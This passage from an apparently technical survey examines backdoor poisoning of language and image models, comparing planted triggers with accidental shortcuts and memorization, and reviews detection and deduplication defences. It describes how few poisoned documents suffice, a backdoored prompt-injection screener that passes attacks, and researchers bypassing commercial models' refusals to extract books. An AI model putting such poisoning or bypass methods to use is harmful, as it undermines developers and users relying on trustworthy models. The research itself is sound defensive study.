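If this reading is right, methods for accidental shortcuts should also work on planted ones. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) tested this on MultiNLI in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They put a straight double quotation mark, which is rare in this dataset, in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the training examples whose hypothesis follows from the premise. They then tested the model on difficult examples with the mark in front of every hypothesis. Their remedy for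 accidental shortcuts, which makes a model less confident on training examples with strong cues, partly counteracted the planted cue in this preliminary experiment.

The quotation mark was a common cue, however. MultiNLI has 392,702 training examples in three classes of similar size, so about 13,000 of them would have carried the mark. Its frequency is closer to that of the negation words that models pick up by accident than to that of a trigger in 250 documents. Du and colleagues found that such common words have a large influence on BERT. In 51.3% of the MultiNLI examples, at least one of the two words that most affected its answer was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with a label.

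He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used a statistical test for accidental shortcuts to find poisoned text. For a word $a$ that occurs in $n$ training examples, they compare how often those examples have the label $y$ with how common $y$ is in the whole dataset:

$$z = \frac{\hat p(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}}.$$

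A score far from zero means the association is unlikely to be due to chance. He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples in four text datasets, then discarded every example containing a word with an extreme score. When the triggers were rare words, this removed every poisoned example from all four datasets, along with at most 3.6% of the clean ones. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the method again removed every poisoned example, but on one dataset it also discarded 24.6% of the clean ones, probably because the sentence contained ordinary words.

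In a third attack, they rewrote texts to give them a particular grammatical structure, much like the syntactic templates that Shaib and colleagues studied. The word scores missed 25.9% of these examples on a dataset of news articles. They missed at most 1.2% on the other three datasets, even though no single word was the trigger.

The planted correlations stood out partly because the poisoning rate was so high. If two labels are equally common and the trigger always occurs with the same one, the formula reduces to $z = \sqrt{n}$. Poisoning 20% of the largest two-label sentiment dataset that He and colleagues used creates about 13,500 poisoned examples, for a score of 116. With 250 poisoned examples, the score is about 16. An ordinary word that occurs 1,000 times, 80% of the time with one label, scores 19. A rare trigger can therefore look less suspicious than an ordinary word, even though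 it perfectly correlates with the label.

### Spare capacity for a second rule

Clean accuracy stays high after a successful attack because the model has enough capacity to learn the attacker's rule as well as the correct one. Manoj and Blum formalized this idea as **memorization capacity**. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that gives the true labels, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and $D$ the distribution of clean inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for any choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives every input in $X_i$ the label $b_i$ and still agrees with $h^*$ on inputs drawn from $D$ with probability 1.

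"Memorization" here means the ability to attach arbitrary labels to inputs that do not occur in clean data, not example memorization.

A small example shows where the room comes from. Each input has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, lies between 1 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −1 for the other, and the second, $x_2$, is always zero in clean data. The model decides by the sign of

$$x_1 + w x_2.$$

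Every value of $w$ gives perfect results on clean data, so a few poisoned examples can determine $w$. When the trigger sets $x_2$ to 1, it has no effect if $w = 0$. But if $w = 3$, even an input with $x_1 = -2$ gets a score of 1, which puts it in the positive class.

Manoj and Blum prove more generally that a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least $d - s$ if the clean data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions and the classes are separated by a margin. If the clean data fill the whole space, a linear classifier through the origin has zero capacity, because any change to the rule also changes some answers on clean inputs. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even then. For example, if the correct labels along a line switch only once, a classifier that can switch labels seven times can make at least three exceptions, because each exception uses two switches.

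Their main theorem is that a backdoor attack can succeed if the memorization capacity is at least one, and cannot succeed if it is zero. Here, the capacity counts only sets of inputs that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and $\delta$ the probability that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, is the largest number of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.

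The amount of clean data does not appear in this formula. Four years later, Souly and colleagues found much the same in language models, where about 250 poisoned documents were enough for very different amounts of clean text. But the formula does not explain why 250 were enough. The VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so the bound for a model with billions of weights is far above 250. The theorem also assumes that training finds a classifier that makes no errors on the training data, and Manoj and Blum note that arguments based on the VC dimension do not account for how well neural networks generalize.

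A common shortcut does not need spare capacity. A network that relies on grass to recognize cows misclassifies cows on sand, some of which are in the training data. It therefore makes mistakes on clean data that an attacker's ideal backdoored model would not make. This difference depends more on how rare the feature is than on whether someone planted it, since the other training data constrain a pink background that appears in one photograph almost as little as they constrain a planted patch.

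### Is a trigger distinguishable from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The resulting network was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But a dataset could also have contained photos of cats that were really wearing hats. If the images and labels in the two datasets were the same, an algorithm given only those would have to produce the same result for both.

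Khaddaj and colleagues also give examples where the attacker changes no training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image makes an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they consider the ball a backdoor by most definitions. Other researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes the label "deer" more likely.

The hats are a better example of a trigger than the tennis ball. Manoj and Blum require that a trigger leave the true label unchanged, as a hat does. Adding a tennis ball arguably changes the label, because the picture then does show a tennis ball and the classifier's answer is not clearly wrong.

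The argument also applies only to a defender who has nothing but the dataset, without records of where each image came from or a small set of trusted images. Even then, the defender may not need to know where a cue came from. Someone who wants a classifier to stop mistaking hats for cats can treat both collections the same way.

What remains is still important. Every defence needs an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues find several in existing defences, for example that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network, or that they do not help the model on clean data. They propose another, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output for the correct training label on examples with the feature $\phi$, after training on exactly $k$ other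 examples that have it. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the planted one first.

To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack on random halves of the poisoned data and estimated how strongly each training image depended on the trigger. In seven of the eight experiments, a poisoned image ranked above a clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, with 5% of the images poisoned, the figure was only 60.9%. A random half of that dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked very well. Training on random 30% portions instead raised the figure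 to 99.3%.

A search algorithm based on this assumption found enough of the poisoned images to restore accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85.1%, though ordinary accuracy fell by a few points. But strength does not distinguish spurious features from core ones. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each additional picture of it helps a lot. On a dataset with many such breeds, an algorithm that removes the strongest features could discard the rare examples that, according to Feldman's long-tail argument, a model should memorize.

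### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Researchers use the term **natural backdoor** for a pattern that works like a planted trigger in a model trained normally on clean data, though strictly speaking it is not a backdoor because nobody put it there. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a patch that works this way on a VGG-16 image network and proposes that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

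Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for such triggers in six language models for code. For each model and task, they chose a target answer and used optimization to find a variable or function name that pushed the model towards it. Renaming a variable consistently does not change what a program does, so it should not affect a model's judgment of whether the program has a defect. In another task, they tried to make the model write "open" instead of "close" when summarizing a function. They studied 44 combinations of model and target.

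The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for the three most thoroughly tested models, all small and several years old. A fourth task, code search, uses a different measure.

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, both directions | 18.1 and 57.2 | 2.8 and 9.9 | 62.3 and 73.8 |
| Code summaries, four word changes | 1.3 to 9.9 | 7.1 to 22.4 | 1.0 to 5.2 |
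| Code repair, four symbol changes | 2.2 to 9.1 | 1.2 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 3.9 |

Two backdoors planted for comparison worked close to 100% of the time on all three defect detectors. In StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, somewhat larger models with about a billion parameters, the natural triggers for code summaries worked 2.6 to 10.4% of the time.

Chen and colleagues trace the natural triggers to biases in the training data. In code search and code summarization, every trigger they examined contained at least one word with an unusually strong association with the target. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing another word. When they retrained CodeBERT with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, the success rate in defect detection stayed around 40%. Triggers transferred best between models trained on the same dataset.

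Some of these triggers may not be shortcuts learned from the data. The five words with the strongest associations did hardly better than random words when the researchers used them as triggers on their own. One successful trigger for the defect detector was "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". "Token" occurs in only 2 of the dataset's examples, "Operation" in 7 and "Choice" in none, so the model cannot have learned to react to the full name by seeing it. An optimizer that tries many combinations may instead find inputs that confuse the model, as it does for **adversarial examples**, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

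The highest success rates also come from weak classifiers. The three defect detectors chose between two answers and were right on only 60 to 66% of the test functions, so many of their predictions may have been easy to flip. The comparison with random words covered code search and summaries but not defect detection, where it would have been most useful.

In code search, some of the cues may not be spurious. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a snippet with a hard-coded password-like key from sixth place to second. Ranking insecure code higher is bad for the programmer, but the variable name "filename" is reasonable evidence that the code deals with files.

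### Speed and strength

Planted and accidental cues both vary in how quickly a network learns them. Du and colleagues found that language models learn common shortcut words very early in training. The evidence on poisoned examples conflicts. An early study found that networks are at first more accurate on clean examples than on poisoned ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) objects that this study covered only simple BadNets-style attacks, and bases its defence on the observation that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones.

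The cows and camels example suggests how both could be true. In that example, the core feature has size 1 and occurs in every training example. If a trigger of size $a$ occurs in a share $\rho$ of the examples, its effect on the margin of those examples initially grows about $a^2\rho$ times as fast as the effect of the core feature. To match the core feature's rate, the trigger has to be ten times its size if 1% of the examples are poisoned, and a hundred times its size if 0.01% are. An example with a wrong label also stays misclassified until the trigger outweighs the core feature, which points to the true class. The network can therefore learn a strong trigger that occurs in many examples before the core features, and a weak or rare one after them.

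Strength does not clearly separate planted backdoors from accidental shortcuts either. The planted triggers in the code models worked far more often than the natural ones, and they moved the models' internal representations further. In the last layer of CodeBERT, the average shift was 7.8 for a planted trigger and 2.8 for a natural one. But some accidental shortcuts are stronger than these natural triggers. BERT learned the word-overlap shortcut by accident, and it caused the model to get every HANS pair with swapped subject and object wrong.

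Defences against planted backdoors work only partly against natural ones. Chen and colleagues tried five of them on the natural triggers, and four did not work consistently. One of these four lowered the triggers' success rate against UniXcoder in defect detection from 68.1% to 28.7% but raised it against CodeT5 from 6.4% to 11.9%. The fifth, which trains the model to unlearn known triggers, was effective overall and lowered the rate against UniXcoder to 1.2%.

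### Deliberate shortcuts that are not backdoors

An attacker can also plant a common shortcut. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies **availability attacks**, in which someone makes almost invisible changes to training images so that a model trained on them does badly on normal images. People could use such attacks to stop companies from training on their photographs without permission.

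Yu and colleagues found that the changes in four such attacks were very easy to classify. A linear model given only the changes fitted the right label for 91.5 to 100% of them, compared with 49.9% for the ordinary images. To test whether this simplicity was enough for an attack to work, they generated random patterns that a linear model could separate by class and added them to images. These patterns worked about as well as the existing attacks and took seconds to generate for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods.

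A model trained on data altered by an availability attack relies on a shortcut that somebody created on purpose. It does not have a backdoor, because it fails on ordinary inputs, while a backdoored model works normally on them. Most availability attacks also change each image differently, while a typical backdoor repeats one trigger.

At the other extreme, only the attacker can use the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers an attacker who trains the whole model for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly alter any input so that the model misclassifies it. Finding these alterations requires the key, whereas anyone might discover and exploit a natural adversarial example. Accidental shortcuts have no such key, but neither do most backdoors in the experiments described so far, and anyone who learns the trigger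 can use those backdoors.

### When a conditional rule is a backdoor

Deliberately training a model to respond to a trigger is not enough to make that response a backdoor. Language models follow many conditional rules that nobody would call backdoors, such as answering in German when the question is in German or writing code when someone asks for a program. Developers train some of these responses on purpose, and the model behaves normally when the condition is absent.

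In classification, Manoj and Blum's requirement solves much of this problem. The trigger must leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model that changes its answer because of the trigger makes a mistake. A special character in a spam email meets this requirement because the email is still spam, but asking a question in German does not, because it changes what a good answer looks like. Many requests to a language model, however, have no single correct answer. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, three Latin-sounding words made a model switch to German, which would be a feature if the developers had documented the words as a command.

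The definition of "backdoor" therefore has to refer to harm, which depends on whose interests count. Manoj and Blum mention Fawkes, a tool for protecting personal photographs from face recognition that, by their account, works by backdoor poisoning. It benefits the people in the photographs and harms the company trying to recognize them. Similarly, a hidden watermark can protect a model's owner, but a customer might object to the model's undisclosed response to it.

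Another definition would count a rule as a backdoor only if the people who run and use the model don't know about it or don't accept it. This would exclude the German answers and a documented watermark, and include a secret command that switches off refusals. But the label would then depend on facts outside the model, such as contracts and documentation, so two identical networks could differ in whether they contain a backdoor. Someone searching a language model for backdoors therefore has to decide in advance which responses are unacceptable, or they will mostly find rules the model is supposed to follow.

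## Is learning a trigger the same as memorizing a text?

Learning a trigger resembles memorizing a text in that a few training documents have a lasting effect on a language model, and a few words in a prompt can elicit that effect. But a model that has memorized a text reproduces the words of its training data, while a trigger changes how the model responds to inputs it has never seen. How much the two differ depends partly on how one measures memorization, and the common measures can give different results for the same model.

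### Canaries and exposure

A language model can give a sentence a high probability without having memorized it. A good model gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) therefore added a sentence of their own, called a **canary**, to the training text, for example "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict random digits, so the researchers could compare the canary's probability with the probabilities of all the other numbers they could have inserted.

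They sort the candidates by the probability the trained model gives them, with the most likely one at rank 1, and define the canary's **exposure** as

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of $\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$ bits, the maximum. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, and each halving of the rank adds another bit.

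In one experiment, a small network trained on 5 megabytes of financial news rated its canary the most likely of the billion candidates. The second most likely candidate differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. The network had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store all its training text, and it had not started to overfit.

A secret can have high exposure even if the model does not produce it unprompted. After "The random number is", this network's most likely next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. In a similar test with a social security number, the network completed the number when given its first two to four digits.

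The number of insertions needed for memorization varies widely between models. In an English–Vietnamese translation model, one insertion raised the canary's exposure to about 10 bits, meaning that roughly one candidate in a thousand ranked as high, and four led to full memorization. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, exposure reached only 10 bits after 10,000 insertions, and canaries inserted once left no measurable trace. Carlini and colleagues point out that Smart Compose, which was trained on over a billion word sequences, processed each canary less often than a model that goes through a small dataset many times. In their small network, exposure jumped after every gradient step that included the canary and then mostly fell until the next pass.

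Researchers still use this method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, because exposure can reveal a slight effect when the model's generated text shows none. But exposure values from different studies are hard to compare, because the maximum possible value depends on the number of candidates.

### Extraction with a prompt

Canaries show how readily a model memorizes planted text, but not how much of its ordinary training text it can reproduce. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a passage **extractable** with $k$ tokens of context if the model, always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces it exactly when given the $k$ tokens that precede it in the training data. In their tests, each passage was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

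They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the public dataset it had trained on, and found three regularities:

- A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Passages that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to be extractable. The share grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- Longer prompts helped too. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

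These percentages come from a sample with far more repeated text than the dataset as a whole. The researchers estimate that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the full dataset.

To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference therefore came from GPT-Neo having seen the passages in training.

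The regularities have largely held up. *Shared Path* (2025) tested multilingual models and again found that longer prompts usually led the models to reproduce more memorized text. The rate of exact reproduction rose from 0.32% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56% in one with 13 billion. In another family of models, though, the largest memorized less than a smaller one.

### The rest of the training data matters too

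The GPT-Neo study used text that was already repeated in the training data, so passages with many copies may have differed from the rest in other ways. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead chose at random which texts to repeat. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times.

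The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger dataset. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than inserting them throughout.

Dilution seems to matter less for triggers, since about 250 poisoned documents worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments for very different amounts of clean text. But Wei and colleagues tracked a gradual rise in memorization, while Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack passed a threshold and tried only three numbers of poisoned documents in pretraining. They could have missed a moderate effect of dilution on triggers. The two studies agree better on timing, since poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning also had little lasting effect.

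In the *Hubble* models, the number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on how it is measured. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave a measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages inserted four times than to passages it had not seen. When measured by exact reproduction, the two sets of passages showed no difference until the inserted ones appeared 16 times.

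### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that reproducing a string does not prove memorization, since a model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have calculated the answer. They instead measure memorization by compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that the text takes fewer bits to encode with the model's help than with a reference model alone, which represents general knowledge of the language.

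Researchers measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random tokens, which have no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. The number of bits a model stored grew with the dataset up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

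That figure is not a constant for all neural networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and estimated 0.78 bits per parameter for its models. Both figures describe what training achieved, and a better training method might store more. (Neither is the same as Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity, which counts sets of inputs, not bits.)

Models have too little capacity to memorize most of their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, so it could store only about 0.002 bits per training token. This calculation assumes that the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, holds for a model several hundred times larger.

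Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity. As the dataset grew further, the models memorized less and learned more general patterns. After training on a large, carefully deduplicated dataset, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their correct completions were good guesses.

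### Whole books and training questions

Even at an average of 0.002 bits per token, a model can memorize particular texts, because it can store much more of some texts than of others. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models of 2025. They mostly chose books that earlier work had found memorized in an open model, and they counted only long, nearly exact passages. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their refusals.

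These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most experiments recovered at most 10% of a book, but a model that refuses to recite a text may well have stored it.

Near-exact matching can also miss a great deal. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the smaller, carefully selected datasets that developers use after pretraining to teach skills such as following instructions and solving maths problems. Training on these datasets uses special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The researchers gave open models only the opening part of this format and let them continue. The models often wrote a question and an answer much like those in the datasets.

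String comparison suggested that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had memorized almost none of this output. The researchers then compared texts by their **embeddings**, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found at least ten times as many matches. In one case, the model had reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options. This pair had a similarity of 0.986 by embeddings but only 0.699 by string comparison, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9.

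A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on the output scored 78.5% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 73.8% for one trained on the original data. But it did much worse on a test of following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

However, similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than identical wording. A model that has learned to write a certain kind of maths question will sometimes produce one close to one of the 939,000 training examples without having stored that example. Comparing its output with questions from the same source that were held out of the training set would show how often that happens.

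A second result is harder to explain this way. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because the training rewards good answers and doesn't directly reward repeating the questions. The probability the model assigned to some questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ before this training to $10^{-5}$ afterward, and the researchers don't know why.

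### A sentence, a label and a trigger

The table adds a third case, example memorization, in which a model gets the label of a training example right only because it trained on that example.

| | Memorized sentence | Memorized label | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model stores | A particular sequence of words | The label of one particular example | A link between a pattern and an output |
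| What recalls it | The words that came before it in training | The example itself | Many different inputs that contain the pattern |
| Effect on unseen inputs | Little, unless they contain the same opening | Mostly on close look-alikes of the example | A changed output on many inputs with the pattern |
| Role of repetition | More copies of the same text help, and more of other text hurts | One example can be enough, if training passes over it many times | More examples with the pattern help, even if they differ otherwise |
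| How to measure it | Exposure, or exact completion of a prompt | Train with and without the example | Add the pattern to new inputs and count the changed outputs |

A model can learn a trigger from very few examples, just as it can memorize a sentence or label, but it then applies the trigger as a rule to new inputs, the way it would use a feature.

The evidence for the first half is strong. The small network retained a social security number from a single sentence in 5 megabytes of text, and in *Hubble* a single copy of a test question measurably raised accuracy on some tests. Similarly, one to three marked images were enough for a network to learn Yang and colleagues' strongest noise pattern. In each case a few examples had a larger effect than their share of the data would suggest, probably because little else in the data contradicted them.

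Learning a trigger differs most clearly from memorizing a text in how it affects new inputs. Wei and colleagues found that models which had memorized the answers to test questions hardly improved on other questions from the same tests, and sometimes got worse. On WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides which word fills a gap, changing the format of memorized questions made the models less accurate on them than on questions they had never seen. A planted trigger, by contrast, counts as successful only if it works on new inputs.

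Recalling a memorized text also depends more on context than responding to a trigger does. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced about twice as many passages when the prompt supplied 450 tokens of the original text instead of 50. In *Hubble*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16 copies of a biography filled in personal details almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when it contained only the name. A three-word trigger, such as the one that made Pythia switch to German, works without the text that surrounded it in training.

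Learning speed supports the same conclusion. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* compared the loss on poisoned and clean images for nine attacks. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster in the first passes through the data, and the stronger the attack, the faster it fell. The proposed explanation is that the trigger gives all the poisoned images an easy, explicit link to the target class. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that networks rarely forget poisoned images once learned, and also attributes this to what the images have in common. By contrast, a network has to fit mislabelled photographs one by one when they have nothing in common.

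Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* that a backdoor is a form of memorization, in which the model memorizes an element that many training texts share, such as a word, a phrase or a grammatical structure. By their definition, a model has memorized a trigger if adding it to an input changes the answer to the target label with probability at least $\beta$. This is close to an attack success rate on new inputs, so the disagreement over whether to separate learning a trigger from memorizing a text is mostly about the word "memorization".

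Their argument suggests a common explanation for both kinds of learning. When a whole passage recurs unchanged, the model can lower its loss by learning the passage, but when only a short pattern and the response recur in varying text, the pattern is the only reliable cue. One could test this directly by training one model on copies of a single poisoned document and another on the same number of poisoned documents with different text around each trigger, then comparing how well the trigger works in new contexts.

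### Where the border is unclear

Some memorized text does become usable in new contexts. Wei and colleagues also trained models on differently worded versions of each biography. These models could still supply the personal details, and after many repetitions the larger one recalled them from the name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. That fits the idea that varying the surrounding text helps a model learn the part that stays the same. But a model trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, still failed to answer the originals.

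The marker that opens the user's turn is another mixed case. It is a short pattern that steers the model towards a certain kind of output, like a trigger, but it can also make the model reproduce training text, like the opening of a memorized passage. In OLMo 2, it moderately raised the average similarity to the nearest training example, from 0.857 to 0.892. It is not a spurious trigger, because developers add it so that the model will respond to it.

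An attacker can also deliberately combine trigger learning with memorization. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes backdoors in which the trigger makes the model output a piece of its training data. A model may also memorize poisoned documents word for word while learning the trigger in them, even if the attacker didn't intend this. One method of searching for hidden triggers starts from the memorized text that such a model leaks.

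A model can learn a different rule from the one the attacker intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a backdoor in a small model that screens prompts for injected instructions. The trigger cited a section of one RFC, a type of internet standards document. After training on 25 poisoned examples and 546 clean ones, the model let attacks through whenever they came with the trigger. At full strength, the backdoor also responded to citations of other RFCs, with an average success rate of 96%, compared with 17% for similar citations of other standards. The model had mainly learned to react to "RFC" rather than to citations in general.

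A different small model, trained with the same trigger, reacted instead to almost any opening phrase that began with "per", the first word of the trigger. When the trigger was made of common English words, the backdoor still activated after some changes of wording, but no other kind of phrase in the test activated it. These small models learned neither a fixed string nor a concept that a person would recognize, and nobody could have predicted from the poisoned examples alone which phrases would activate the backdoor. Lelle's models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

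### What deduplication removes

If repetition drives memorization, removing repeated text should reduce it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) recommends removing repeated text before training and reports that this generally does not harm a model's predictions and sometimes improves them. *Merlin* (2026), which summarizes this research, reports that removing exact repeats made verbatim memorization about ten times rarer.

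Removing duplicates from the training data does not eliminate memorization. Carlini and colleagues extracted some passages that appeared only a few times in GPT-Neo's training data. Inexact copies can also contribute to memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a sequence in the training data, then tested how well the model's output revealed that the sequence had been there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 for exact copies and 0.87 for copies with four tokens replaced. A few replacements at regular intervals would hide such copies from a program that looks for matching stretches of 50 tokens.

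Deduplication is still necessary with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) points out that many copies of an example can still have a large effect together. By the same reasoning, 250 poisoned documents can have a large combined effect, whether or not they are copies of each other.

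Deduplication does little to stop a model from learning a trigger. It would remove nearly all the copies if an attacker posted the same document 250 times, but probably none of the documents if the attacker put the trigger into 250 different ones. These documents share only a few words, far fewer than the 50 tokens that deduplication programs look for. Removing every short phrase that occurs more than once would destroy the dataset. Deduplication also can't stop a model from memorizing the label of an example that occurs only once.

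Wang and colleagues therefore search for repeated elements instead of repeated texts. Their method lists the words, phrases, grammatical structures and styles that occur in more than a set share of the training examples. This list will include common words like "the", so the method tests each candidate by adding it to examples that lack it and checking whether the model's answers switch to one label. If they do, it removes the training examples with that element and retrains the model. On three text classification datasets and four kinds of attack, this reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about eight and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.85%.

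Such a search suits small datasets in which the attacker has poisoned a substantial share of the examples. In pretraining data, a great many harmless names and phrases occur in 250 documents or more, and a threshold low enough to catch the trigger would flag them all. The search also requires knowing which response to look for. A classifier has only a few labels to try, but a language model could respond to a trigger in almost any way.

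## What happens inside a network when a trigger or a shortcut cue appears?

Suppose a backdoored language model switches from English to French whenever it reads a trigger. Training may have built a separate pathway used only for this, or it may have linked the trigger to parts of the model that already produce French. This matters for defence because a separate pathway should show up as unusual activity inside the model, while the existing parts may look much as they do when the model writes ordinary French. In the models researchers have examined most closely, the early steps are specific to the trigger, and the last steps mostly use parts that the model also uses without it.

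### How researchers look inside a language model

Most current language models are **transformers**. For each input token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the **residual stream**, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, **attention heads** add information carried from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position.

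**Activation patching** measures how much one component contributes to a model's prediction. Researchers run the model on two inputs, for example one with a real trigger and another with a fake trigger. They then copy the component's output from the first run into the second and measure how far the second prediction moves towards the first.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers also call these items features, but they are directions in the model's activations, while core and spurious features are properties of the input.

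### Trigger heads and language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies GAPERON, a family of French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. GAPERON's developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, the other in German.

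The researchers took 1,000 English web passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words and translated both parts. Then they made two rankings of the attention heads:

1. For the **trigger heads**, they gave the model an English opening followed by either the real trigger or one of ten fake ones, which were Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They replaced each head's output after a fake trigger with its average output after the real one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first French (or German) token of the continuation.
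2. For the **language heads**, they used no trigger. They compared an opening in French with the same opening in English and patched the heads in the same way.

They compared the top ten heads of each ranking using the **Jaccard index**, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33, because the lists contained 15 different heads and shared five of them. For German it was 0.43, or six shared heads. Across all models and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43.

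The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and the expected index is below 0.01. But some heads may strongly affect the output whatever the task, which would make the lists overlap more than chance predicts. A comparison with the top heads for an unrelated task would show how much of the overlap is specific to language.

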